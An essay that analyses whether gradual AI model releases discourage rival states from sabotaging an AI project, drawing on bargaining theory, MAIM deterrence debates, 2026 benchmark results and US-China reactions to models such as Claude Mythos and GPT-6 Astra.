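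Uncertainty can also make a state more likely to act. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash examine the factors that might tempt a state to attack a rival's AGI project. According to a summary of their analysis, RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty about what AGI will bring could make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but it could also discourage leaders from taking great risks while the size and nearness of the danger are unclear. The 30% example captures only the second effect because it assumes a government that averages the possibilities. A government that assumed the worst would treat the rise as certain and act.

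The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks that governments in doubt tend to assume the worst. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays, includes opposing views on whether fast progress is dangerous. Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period before AGI in which states cannot tell what their rivals can do or how they would respond to pressure, so faster development might be safer if governments could follow it through published tests and estimates of computing power. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, replies in effect that speed itself is the problem, because competitors cut corners on safety and the pace of change makes international crises likely.

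Kreps's argument is a serious objection to the idea that slowness helps, but it depends on her condition that others can see what is happening. A fast and visible rise would remove the rival's doubts, and in the four-step example only those doubts kept the rival from acting. Kreps expects better information to prevent wars that start by mistake, but it would not prevent a war that a well-informed rival had good reason to start.

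### Other reasons to wait

A government with a short horizon may let small steps pass even if it can see where they lead. Suppose *d* is only 0.8, perhaps because the rival's leaders expect to leave office soon. They would still act against the single leap, by 0.240 to 0.180, but they would accept the four steps because the final position is so distant that they discount it heavily. Splitting up the advance works against such a government, although the delay matters as much as the size of the steps.

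Leaders' careers also affect whether they act. In Powell's model of domestic politics, a ruling faction chooses a war that harms the country as a whole only if fighting improves the faction's chances of staying in power. A leader could hardly claim public credit for secretly sabotaging a foreign AI company, and might be blamed if the operation failed and became known.

The cost of acting can also be too high for any single advance to justify. If a conflict cost each side 0.2 instead of 0.1, the rival would accept even a leap from 0.4 to 0.8 in one period (0.36 against 0.39). An open strike on a nuclear power's data centers might well be that costly. But *Superintelligence Strategy* describes measures ranging from quiet tampering to open attack, so no single value of *k* applies to all of them. If covert sabotage cost each side only 0.02, the rival would have reason to use it even against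 the slow ten-step rise (0.079 against 0.032). Gradual progress may therefore make open attacks less likely while leaving a strong incentive for covert ones.

Finally, a government that waits can usually still act later. The rival that gives the four-step rise a 30% chance could wait one period, keeping the 0.6 share that matches its present strength, and act only if *p* has reached 0.5 by then. This plan is worth 0.543 on average, compared with 0.5 for acting immediately, even though the advancing state concedes nothing. Waiting remains better until the chance of the rise passes about 53%.

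The same reasoning may apply again after the next release, and a government can postpone its decision several times without ever choosing to accept the final outcome. The danger is that it loses the ability to act while it waits. *Superintelligence Strategy* considers the possibility of a state moving its data centers deep underground to protect them from missiles. That would be slow and extremely expensive, but a rival that had counted on striking later could find it was too late.

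### What the model leaves out

Peace on the ten-step path depends on concessions. By giving the rival all the benefits for ten periods, the advancing state could raise the value of waiting to 0.581, above the 0.5 from acting. If it conceded nothing and took the share its strength would win in each period, waiting would be worth only 0.295, and a rival certain of the path should act at once. Without concessions, the rise would have to take about 75 periods, instead of seven, for such a rival to prefer waiting.

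A company makes few concessions to a rival state in an ordinary product launch. The rival's citizens may find the new model useful, but the company has agreed to nothing in exchange for the rival government's patience. In principle, a state can also bargain over its own growth. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, observes that states often accept demilitarized zones or abandon weapons programmes so that their opponents have less to fear. An AI equivalent would be a binding agreement to slow development. Iterative deployment is no substitute, because it does not limit how fast the developer builds.

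Powell also assumes that when force is used, one side wins and the division of benefits is settled for good. Sabotage of an AI project would more likely cause a delay, after which the advancing state could rebuild with better security. The rival might have to act several times, taking losses each time, and each success would bring it less than the examples suggest. This gives the rival a further reason to wait, and perhaps to save its one good opportunity for when it matters most.

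Nobody can measure *p* itself. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* explains that the theory is hard to test statistically even for ordinary military power, because researchers need to know what shifts leaders expected, and the historical record mostly shows the power states actually had. For AI, even the direction of the argument is in dispute. James Fearon, who devised the model of territorial bargaining, contends in the Kreps collection that AGI would not free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. If so, *p* could never rise far against a nuclear-armed rival. A leap from 0.4 to only 0.6 in one period would not be worth a conflict (0.170 against 0.195).

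Mistaken beliefs matter too, as Karl Mueller points out in the same collection. A rival that wrongly expects *p* to reach 0.8 has the same reason to attack as one that is correct. The advancing state cannot observe that belief directly, only its rival's inaction. This could mean that the rival doubts the danger, cares mostly about the next few years, expects to lose too much by acting or plans to act later. The rival may also have become used to the releases, a psychological change that Powell's reasoning does not include. These explanations imply very different responses to a decisive advance. A rival that fears heavy losses from conflict would probably still hold back, while a single alarming demonstration could quickly convince one that had doubted the danger.

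## Why no single release crosses a red line

A government that intends to eventually stop a rival's AI project has to decide what would make it act. If it sets the limit too early, it will be threatening sabotage over an ordinary product, but if it sets the limit too late, it may have no time to respond. In nuclear deterrence, governments could watch for a missile launch, but AI progress has so far included no event as clear.

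### What a usable line needs

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drew up a checklist for threats against AI projects in *Refining MAIM* (2025), building on Mazarr's survey of deterrence. It has seven conditions:

1. A state cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The threatening state can monitor the line.
3. The threatening state can communicate the line clearly.
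4. The other side believes the threatening state is able to act.
5. The other side believes the threatening state is willing to act.
6. The threatened harm outweighs what the other side stands to gain.
7. The other side responds to costs and benefits.

Abecassis doubts that MAIM meets the conditions about ability and harm, because sabotage would probably delay a project without ending it. But Abecassis sees the lack of a clear line that anyone could monitor as the main problem.

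Abecassis illustrates the framework with Taiwan. The United States has deliberately left unclear what it would do if China attacked the island, but everyone understands that an attack would raise the question. China cannot take Taiwan by force without a large-scale attack that nobody could miss.

Suppose China wanted to treat public releases of American models the same way. Monitoring them would be easy, since companies announce the date, publish test scores and sell access. China could also communicate the line easily, for instance by naming a test and a maximum score. But the United States does not have to release a model to gain from it. A company could build a powerful system, use it to develop a better one and release neither, so a line on releases fails the first item on the checklist.

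A red line drawn at release also comes too late, because by then the model exists and its developer may already be training the next one. A threat could at most persuade the company to withdraw the product, which Schelling would call compellence, and the company would keep everything it had learned.

### Why capability is hard to divide

China could instead draw its line at a level of capability, and treat each release as evidence of how capable American AI has become. Abecassis considers drawing the line at the abilities that would let AI systems take over AI research, and finds several problems with it.

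One reason no single release crosses a red line is that AI abilities tend to improve together. A company that trains a better programming model will probably also get a better AI researcher, whether or not it wanted one. When OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, it claimed leading results in software engineering, cybersecurity, science and office work. *GPT-6 Astra* includes a perfect score on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench and shows the model filling in an American tax form. A government that objected to the model's hacking ability would have to object to a product that also does routine paperwork.

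Improvement is also uneven across skills. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (published by the research organisation Epoch AI) that Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Two governments could each have drawn a sensible red line that summer, one based on mathematics and the other on software engineering, and found that different companies had crossed them.

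New abilities are also hard to predict. Abecassis points out that developers have been unable to forecast how good their next model will be at finding weaknesses in software. A foreign government, which has to rely on public information and spies, can hardly do better. It therefore cannot say with much confidence that the next model will cross a red line, and it may find out only once the model is finished.

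Developers often improve a model after its release by training it further or adding software that gives it tools and a better memory. A model that was safely below the red line in spring might be above it by autumn without a new launch.

The ability that matters most to rivals, speeding up AI research itself, may be the hardest to divide into clear stages. Abecassis expects the help that researchers get from the best models to grow smoothly. If so, no single month will mark the change from assistance to automation. Rivals who wait until the end of the process have little room for error. A system that writes software by itself is a normal product, but Abecassis worries that a developer could very quickly turn the same ability into something like a cyberweapon that disables a nuclear arsenal.

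Inspections might help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand them. Abecassis considers this circular, because the threat depends on a line that the rival can monitor, and monitoring it requires inspections. Abecassis would rather draw lines much earlier, on chips or concentrations of computing power.

### Salami tactics in the dispute over MAIM

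Critics of MAIM have directly raised the problem of salami tactics at least three times. Abecassis compares AI development to the conflicts over Ukraine and Taiwan, where an aggressor can advance in steps that are each too small to justify a response. In AI, these are steps toward systems that improve themselves.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney describes a different set of steps, in which the United States might slowly increase its computing capacity and the size of its training runs so that China never sees a clear jump to react to. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, makes the same point by comparison with nuclear weapons. A state knows when someone has launched a missile at it, but if the United States moves gradually toward superintelligence, it is hard to say how much AI is too much.

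All three texts are about AI development, and none discusses whether companies release their models to the public. Applying the argument to releases is therefore an inference, and it changes the argument in several ways.

Under Delaney's tactic, a state gives up speed by building data centers slowly to avoid alarming its rival. A company can launch models more often without slowing down, but this only divides the progress outsiders see into smaller steps, and a rival with good spies may not be fooled.

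Releases are also easier to notice than construction or training, because each one has a name, a date and a price. Frequent releases might therefore help a rival draw a line, since they give it regular occasions to object, while new servers in an existing data center do not. But each release is a poor occasion to object, because it is a legal product that people are already using.

Not every critic thinks that the lack of a clear red line makes the threat empty. Delaney lists it among the reasons to doubt that China would act, but still estimates a roughly 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months if it expected a superintelligent America to disempower it. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a lead of months could be decisive. They also see gradual progress as partly benign, and describe AI as having advanced at a "digestible pace" between 2022 and 2025. If they are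 right, a rival that lets each step pass may be judging the danger correctly.

### Where would the line have gone in 2026?

The results of one reasoning test show how these problems might look to a government. The test, which the ARC Prize Foundation introduced in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), places an AI system in simple, game-like environments without instructions. The system has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan its moves. People can solve every environment. The test leaves out language and outside knowledge to measure how well a system handles something new.

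The scoring formula divides the number of actions in a human baseline by the number the system takes, then squares the result. A system that takes ten times as many actions as the baseline to finish a level therefore gets 1%, and one that takes twice as many gets 25%.

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that every frontier model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. The record was still only 1.5% around the start of June, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), but scores then rose sharply.

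| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | All frontier models | Under 1% | – |
| About June 1 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The July score for Opus 5 is from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). For September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both results and explains how the setups differ. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapted setup also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. Zvi Mowshowitz covers the November launches in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).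 The 97.7% for Fable 5.2 is from ARC Prize's *Results* page, which appears to use adapted setups for the leading models from September on.

Suppose that in March the Chinese government had chosen 50% as its line, reasoning that a machine halfway to human performance on unfamiliar problems would be alarming. By late July the record was 30.2%, almost four times what it had been two weeks earlier. Six weeks after that, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, without a model at 45% in between to serve as a warning.

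A line at 20% would have caused a different problem, because GPT-5.6 Sol would have been on both sides of it in the same month. The model scored 7.8% in the official test, then 38.3% when OpenAI reran it with two settings that preserved its reasoning and condensed its history. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted general settings of this kind as fair if developers report them clearly.

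Human performance doesn't provide an obvious line either. On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra scored almost 100% in September and needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score exactly 100%, but on the standard setup it did worse than Fable 5.2, which had come out eight days earlier. A government that waited for the perfect score would have been reacting to a gain of about 0.05 percentage points.

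That launch did not look like a turning point in China either. 凤凰网's *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, reported the perfect score under a headline that called the model a flop and said OpenAI staff had dropped it overnight. One early tester found the model basically unusable. The portal does not represent Beijing's views, but an official who wanted to treat the launch as crossing a red line would have had trouble persuading colleagues who had read the article.

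The score on this test rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in eight weeks. A leap that large ought to provoke a rival, and it counts against the idea that releases arrive in steps too small to notice. But the size of a step depends on the measure. Between the same two OpenAI models, the score on the older ARC-AGI-2 test rose only from 92.5% to 95%, because there was little left to gain. Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, went from 162 to 166, with Fable 5.1 at 164 in between. Officials could have cited the leap as a reason to act or the index as a reason to wait, depending on which they preferred.

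More importantly, none of these numbers measures strategic advantage. A system can master small abstract games without being able to design a missile defence or run a laboratory. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested leading models on some of the real work that Epoch's employees do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, scored 65% on average. The paper's reasons for the gap between tests and real work include that tests favour tasks that are easy to grade and that developers sometimes train for the test. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that the successors to those two models also fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its staff.

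Strategic advantage is also relative, and the size of the gap between countries depends on the test. In October, a new version of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3, while the leading American models scored above 95%. The gap was much smaller on ARC-AGI-2, where DeepSeek scored 78%. Even the larger gap may not last. Tufa Labs won the foundation's separate ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.6%, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all the winning programs are open source and run offline. Anyone can soon download this ability, so it is a weak basis for a decisive lead.

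A test built around strategically important work might do better. The research firm SemiAnalysis has made one that covers eleven subjects, including chip design, cybersecurity, biology and AI self-improvement. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but was bad at software engineering. A rival using this test would still have to decide which subjects should count, and how much.

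### Can a rival manage without a precise line?

Hendrycks and Khoja think the critics ask for too much precision. They argue that MAIM has a usable line, fully automated AI research, and that deterrence can work even if states don't specify lines in advance.

They say sabotage would clearly be justified against a rival doing such research on a huge scale. Abecassis worries that this process could move too fast for any response, but they reply that most projections have it taking months to years to produce superintelligence. If that proved too little time, inspections could help states enforce earlier red lines.

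This line has a large advantage over one based on releases or test scores, because it concerns the activity that might produce a decisive lead. If China cared only about that activity, its silence about GPT-6 Astra would not be evidence about its resolve.

That depends on the American government knowing where the line is. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that China will ever act, and that if China does, each of the next twenty releases is equally likely to be the one that provokes it. After nineteen releases with no Chinese response, the estimated chance that China will ever act drops to about 5%. The twentieth release is still riskier than the first, at about 5% compared with 2.5%, but the threat has lost most of its credibility. If the Americans instead believe that any Chinese line is at full automation, beyond all twenty releases, the estimate stays at 50%.

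Full automation, however, is less distinct than it sounds. A lab could let AI systems write its code, then run its experiments, then choose which experiments to run, while fewer and fewer people approved the results. If a few employees still signed off on each new model, the lab could claim that its research was not fully automated. Outsiders would struggle to prove otherwise, because the lab could make these changes without releasing anything.

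Hendrycks and Khoja respond that vague red lines can deter too. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has tested that threshold by taking down the American power grid. Similarly, Delaney argues that nobody has defined exactly what a Russian drone or jet would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nothing would happen.

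Everyone would recognise that a national blackout or an air raid had gone too far, and the uncertainty is about smaller provocations. With AI, even an extreme advance may be invisible from outside, or look like a somewhat better version of last year's product. Ambiguity can discourage a state from approaching a limit it knows exists, but it is less effective if the state can persuade itself that there is no limit.

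Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threshold can be too vague to deter anyone, and they give "AGI" as an example. The debate over AGI in the autumn of 2026 supports them. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and calls Fable 5.2 "almost" that. Two months earlier, Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, had challenged claims by OpenAI's Greg Brockman that Astra was AGI, and warned that success on the ARC tests does not prove it. If China had promised to act when the United States reached AGI, the two governments could now be arguing over whether it already had.

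Hendrycks and Khoja say that when verbal warnings fail, early escalation can show that the other side has crossed a line. Delaney expects China to begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate before anything worse. A rival that did this partway through a series of releases would break its pattern of not responding, and might make its threat credible again without losing much.

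But sabotage conveys a message only if the target recognises it as sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja maintain that MAIM does not depend on anyone knowing who was responsible, since the risk of losing a project is itself a deterrent. That may be true, but to mark a red line, a rival needs the target to know who attacked and why. A company whose training run went badly might blame its own engineers. Even if it suspected China, it would have to guess which of several advances had provoked the attack, because launches are only weeks apart.

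Both sides could also get used to sabotage. Abecassis reports that in two series of tabletop exercises about advanced AI, the teams playing China and the United States commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both carried on more slowly. Abecassis cautions that the sample is limited, but had not yet seen espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halt AI development in an exercise.

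## How China and the United States have reacted to each other's advances

Chinese officials seem to have grown more worried about American AI in 2026, mainly because of a model that Anthropic kept from the public. If gradual releases had dulled China's reaction, officials should have grown calmer as the models improved. Despite this worry, Beijing has apparently never publicly threatened to sabotage an American AI project, so there is no declared threat to check for signs of weakening.

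### Why a reaction might weaken

A government that reacts less to each new model may have become used to them, a process known in animal research as habituation. In a 1966 review, Thompson and Spencer noted that a response fades faster when the stimulus is weak and frequent. The response recovers if the stimulus stops for a while, and an unfamiliar stimulus can still provoke a full response. Frequent, modest AI releases would be well suited to producing this effect if governments responded as animals do, but that is doubtful because ministries keep records and employ people to stay alert.

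An official may also react less because they have learned from earlier models that did no harm. Suppose the official expects one release in ten to do serious harm, and holds this view as firmly as if they had seen ten releases, one of them harmful. After ten more releases without harm, the estimate falls to one in 20, or 5%. If the next release does cause harm, the estimate rises to two in 21, or almost 10%, so one harmful release almost cancels the effect of ten harmless ones. This learning is reasonable as long as the next model resembles the previous ones.

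Disbelief, by contrast, makes the reaction weak from the start. A convincing demonstration could quickly alarm officials who never accepted that AI could bring a decisive advantage. Other officials may believe the danger is real but think they can do nothing about it. They would try to adapt or catch up, and more evidence of danger would not change their response.

The table shows what each of these explanations predicts for a series of equal steps, along with sensitization.

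| Explanation | Reaction to equal steps | What would strengthen the reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Starts strong, then shrinks | A long pause, or an unfamiliar kind of advance |
| Learning | Shrinks while nothing goes wrong | Evidence of harm |
| Disbelief | Weak from the start | A demonstration that convinces officials |
| Resignation | Weak despite private alarm | Evidence that intervention could work |
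| Sensitization | Grows | Further steps |

### When silence becomes a precedent

Silence can become a precedent even if nobody's feelings change. In 1962, the International Court of Justice awarded the temple of Preah Vihear to Cambodia, partly because it judged that Thailand, by not objecting for decades, had accepted a map that put the temple in Cambodia.

No such rule covers AI. A company that releases a model asks nothing of foreign governments, so China gives up no legal right by ignoring the release. But each release that China lets pass without responding makes it politically harder for its officials to justify sabotage over the next one.

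A government can avoid setting a precedent fairly easily by objecting without acting, which is why states send diplomatic protests over maps and naval patrols. If China wanted to keep open the option of stopping an American project, however, it would have to say that some level of American AI was unacceptable. Complaining that a model is dangerous, or that Chinese users cannot have it, would do much less to preserve that option.

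### The record since ChatGPT

The main episodes since 2022 differ in the size of the advance and in who could use the model. In the table, "controls" means bans, regulations and limits on trade, and "mobilization" means a push to build more AI at home.

| Date | Advance | Size of the step | Public? | Main reactions | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | Small in ability, large in access | Yes, though not offered in China | Chinese companies build rivals and regulators draft rules; American officials worry about AGI | Mobilization, controls |
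| March 2023 | GPT-4 | Large | Yes, though not offered in China | China's leaders call for attention to AGI | Words, mobilization |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | China comes close to the best American reasoning models | Yes, free to download | Trump calls it a wake-up call; agencies ban the app | Words, controls |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos | Large in hacking ability | No | Chinese officials worry in private; the state security minister names it in September | Words |
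| July 2026 | New Moonshot model | Reportedly a rival to some of the best American models | Yes | The US treasury secretary threatens sanctions | Threats |

ChatGPT let anyone with a browser talk to a language model, though it was not much more capable than the models OpenAI already had. GPT-4 was a bigger technical advance. OpenAI reported that it scored in about the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor had scored in about the bottom tenth. The Chinese search company Baidu presented its own chatbot two days after GPT-4's launch. Chinese regulators published draft rules for such systems in April 2023, and later that month the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, called for attention to both the development of AGI and its risks.

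China was trying to catch up and to control what chatbots told its citizens. It showed no public sign of wanting to stop OpenAI, so its response did not begin with a threat that could weaken over time.

ChatGPT also alarmed the American government, even though it was an American product. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that senior Biden administration officials became more concerned about AGI after the release. Policy circles in Washington came to believe that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly and would give lasting dominance to whoever got it first. They concluded that the United States had to keep China from getting there first. The public release therefore made the leading country more alert to AGI and more hostile to its rival's progress. It was not the only cause, since Washington had already restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October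 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out.

### From DeepSeek to Moonshot

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that worked through problems step by step and performed nearly as well as OpenAI's o1. R1 barely advanced the state of the art, but it made the gap between the two countries look much smaller. A week later, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, and President Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry. Several federal agencies and states banned DeepSeek's app from their devices. In April, the US government began to require export licences for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier export rules, but it let sales resume that summer.

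Much of what alarmed investors was already public. In December 2024, DeepSeek had published a cost of about $5.6 million for the final training run of V3, the model on which it built R1, but few people outside the industry paid attention. Investors panicked a month later, after a free app let people use DeepSeek's models on their phones.

In June 2025, former Pentagon official Mark Beall told a House committee that its members were probably numb to headlines about an AI race with China (Beall, 2025). He added that he was grateful for the headlines because they showed that the country had at least partly woken up. Repeated headlines may tire people of the subject while also persuading them that it is important.

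Moonshot AI's July 2026 release is the closest this record comes to a repeated step, because it was again a public Chinese model that seemed to rival the best American ones. This time, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in InternetUA's *Китай дедалі більше хвилюється щодо ШІ-моделі Mythos перед самітом Трампа і Сі* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened unspecified sanctions if American developers found that someone had stolen their intellectual property. China's commerce ministry replied that it would take "all necessary measures" against such threats.

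The move from a wake-up call to threatened sanctions looks like sensitization, but it may instead have been a response to copying. By 2026, American officials were accusing Chinese companies of copying American models, and Bessent's condition for sanctions concerned copying. A Chinese company that reached the same level without copying would not have met that condition. Washington was threatening to punish copying, a much narrower aim than stopping China's progress.

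The Chinese advance also made the American government less willing to restrain its own companies. Trump told reporters in late July that the administration was considering more controls on AI, but that he did not want to be second to China. A White House spokeswoman said the administration was redoubling its efforts to widen the American lead. A Chinese official who read those remarks might reasonably have concluded that Chinese releases were speeding up American AI development.

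### China and Claude Mythos

Before Mythos, the Chinese government's stated concerns about AI were mostly domestic. *Where are China's AI doomers*, a March 2026 New York Times article carried by DT Next, lists jobs, mental health and the Communist Party's control over information. In January 2026, the state news agency reported that a plan to address AI's effects on employment was coming soon.

In April, Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI later estimated, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in its ability to exploit software flaws. It was less clear how much better it was at finding such flaws in practice.

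According to people Bloomberg spoke to, officials in Beijing feared by August that Mythos and similar American models could serve as offensive weapons against China, and they questioned why Anthropic refused China access for ordinary purposes. *China champions open AI to the world* (Stan, 2026) contrasts this private anxiety with a year of public campaigning for open, cheap and shared AI.

The officials had no immediate plans to act against Anthropic or any other American developer. They were preparing responses, such as sanctions or a place on one of China's lists of restricted foreign firms, in case the United States moved against Chinese AI companies. As far as the report shows, an even more capable Mythos would not have triggered a response.

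On 13 September, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published a signed article in the journal of the country's internet regulator that named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber (Stan 2026, *China's state security minister names two US AI models*). He warned that AI was making it markedly more efficient to find software flaws and develop malware, putting China's critical infrastructure at serious risk, but he gave no example of an attack.

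Chen, China's most senior intelligence official, was writing about particular American models almost four years after ChatGPT's release. A habituated government should have been paying them less attention by then, so this counts against habituation, at least in cybersecurity. Learning does not explain his attention either, because he was responding to what the models could do and did not point to harm they had done.

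Even so, the reaction was mild. Cybersecurity came second among Chen's six risks, after AI's effects on political security. In his title, Chen called for a comprehensive security barrier, which is a defensive measure. In Mazarr's terms, it might make an American cyberattack less likely to succeed, but it would not stop the United States from building a stronger model.

Chen named two older models rather than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had launched ten days earlier and advertised for its cybersecurity skills. He may have finished the article before the launch. But a security service may also worry more about a withheld model with a reputation as a cyberweapon than about a better one that anyone can buy, which would fit the idea that ordinary product launches cause less alarm.

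### Disbelief in the warnings

The weekend of Chen's article also showed that Beijing can fear American AI while dismissing American warnings about it. On Saturday, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace of development. The next day, the state-run Global Times called it containment in disguise. On Monday, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, as The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) reports.

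Amodei had given Chinese observers reason to be suspicious by warning that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world and asking Washington to keep restricting exports of advanced chips. According to Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, cited in The News International, Beijing saw irony in an American request for cooperation that came with limits on computing power. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) describes a Chinese view that calls for a slowdown are an attempt to preserve the American lead.

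People can distrust the motives of those who warn about AI and still worry about the technology, but some Chinese officials and commentators also doubt the danger itself. Lily Kuo's New York Times report, which appeared in The Straits Times as *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), contrasts Silicon Valley's fear of an AI that nobody can stop with a simple response Beijing might make: pull the plug, shut down the internet and arrest whoever was responsible. Many people in China see warnings of doom as remote and Western.

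Such disbelief may or may not make a government less likely to stop a rival, depending on what it doubts. A government that thinks humans will always be able to control AI would not fear a machine uprising, but it would have good reason to fear a superintelligence under its rival's control. Chinese confidence that humans can always shut AI down could therefore make an American lead look more dangerous.

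An official who doubts the economic and military value of AI has little reason to risk a conflict over an American laboratory. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* quotes warnings in China that provinces copying each other's AI projects could end up with overcapacity and bad debts. Those warnings are about wasteful investment, however, and officials could share them while still believing in the technology.

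Jacob Stokes wrote *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He finds that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but does not guide the Chinese AI community as it guides Silicon Valley, and perhaps never will. If he is right, China's calm about American progress toward AGI may come partly from not sharing the American view of what is at stake.

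There is less evidence of resignation. openDemocracy's *Understanding China's pragmatic AI optimism* traces Chinese enthusiasm partly to memories of poverty and national humiliation, and to a conviction that nobody can resist technological progress. That conviction sounds like resignation, but in practice it makes people determined to adopt AI quickly. Someone who holds it may be unlikely to propose sabotage and quite likely to propose building more data centers.

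American reactions to warnings have also been inconsistent. In September 2026, a former Anthropic researcher wrote on X that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the post had 142 million views and that many members of Congress were calling for new regulation. Amodei and others had given similar warnings for years without such an effect. If those warnings had made Congress less responsive, that change was reversed very quickly.

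Trump was less impressed, writing on 14 September that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president. A day earlier, he had said that "whoever wins AI, wins." So a country can become more sensitive to AI even if the leader who would order an intervention does not. The same division could exist in Beijing, where it would be much harder to see.

The response to the researcher's post resembles the panic over DeepSeek. In both cases, people reacted to information that had been available for some time, once something drew their attention to it. Neither habituation nor sensitization predicts this pattern well, because both describe steady change. A government that did not react to a long series of releases may still react sharply to a technically unremarkable one.

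### Has anyone threatened to stop a rival's AI?

The closest thing to a Chinese threat was a remark by Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a think tank. According to *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026), he told a conference in Malaysia that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance." Gao does not speak for the government, and he did not mention sabotage in that remark.

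Gao suggested that China could resist American dominance by offering open-source AI, and that its control of rare earths could keep the United States from turning better AI into weapons. The second idea has some support in the CNAS report, where Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, since a state would still have to convert it into wealth and military power. A country that controlled materials needed for that conversion could wait longer before acting, and would not have to attack a data center.

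American analysts have been more explicit about intervention. The CNAS report, published on 27 August 2026, recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene to keep China from developing AGI. It also recommends tracking the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems, and preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. Stokes admits that AGI may be neither a distinct nor an observable event, so the United States could also struggle to tell when China had crossed a red line.

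The summary and recommendations do not mention military strikes. *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026), from the Taiwanese site 蕃新聞, links them mainly to remarks Stokes made at an online event in early September. In the article, Stokes says American agencies should work out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures. The options he discussed ranged from diplomacy and cyber operations to attacks on the data centers that train or run a Chinese AGI, and he acknowledged that these could lead to full-scale war.

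Other accounts, including 华侨网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), say the strike option appears in the report itself. That article calls the idea reckless but notes that a think tank's report is not American policy. The same caution applies to Gao, since neither government has adopted these positions.

Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes a passage on what a "laggard state" could do about a rival's AGI. It could sabotage the system by sending in people or by hacking, and Stokes thinks a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He was thinking of an America that had fallen behind, but the reasoning applies equally to China, which is behind.

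The Chinese commentator Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Global Times, answered with a threat of his own. He wrote that China should treat an attack on its data centers as a declaration of war and strike back at American bases in Asia, and even at the United States itself. He said he wanted to deter such an attack, not to start a war. His threat would protect Chinese AI but would not limit what the United States could develop.

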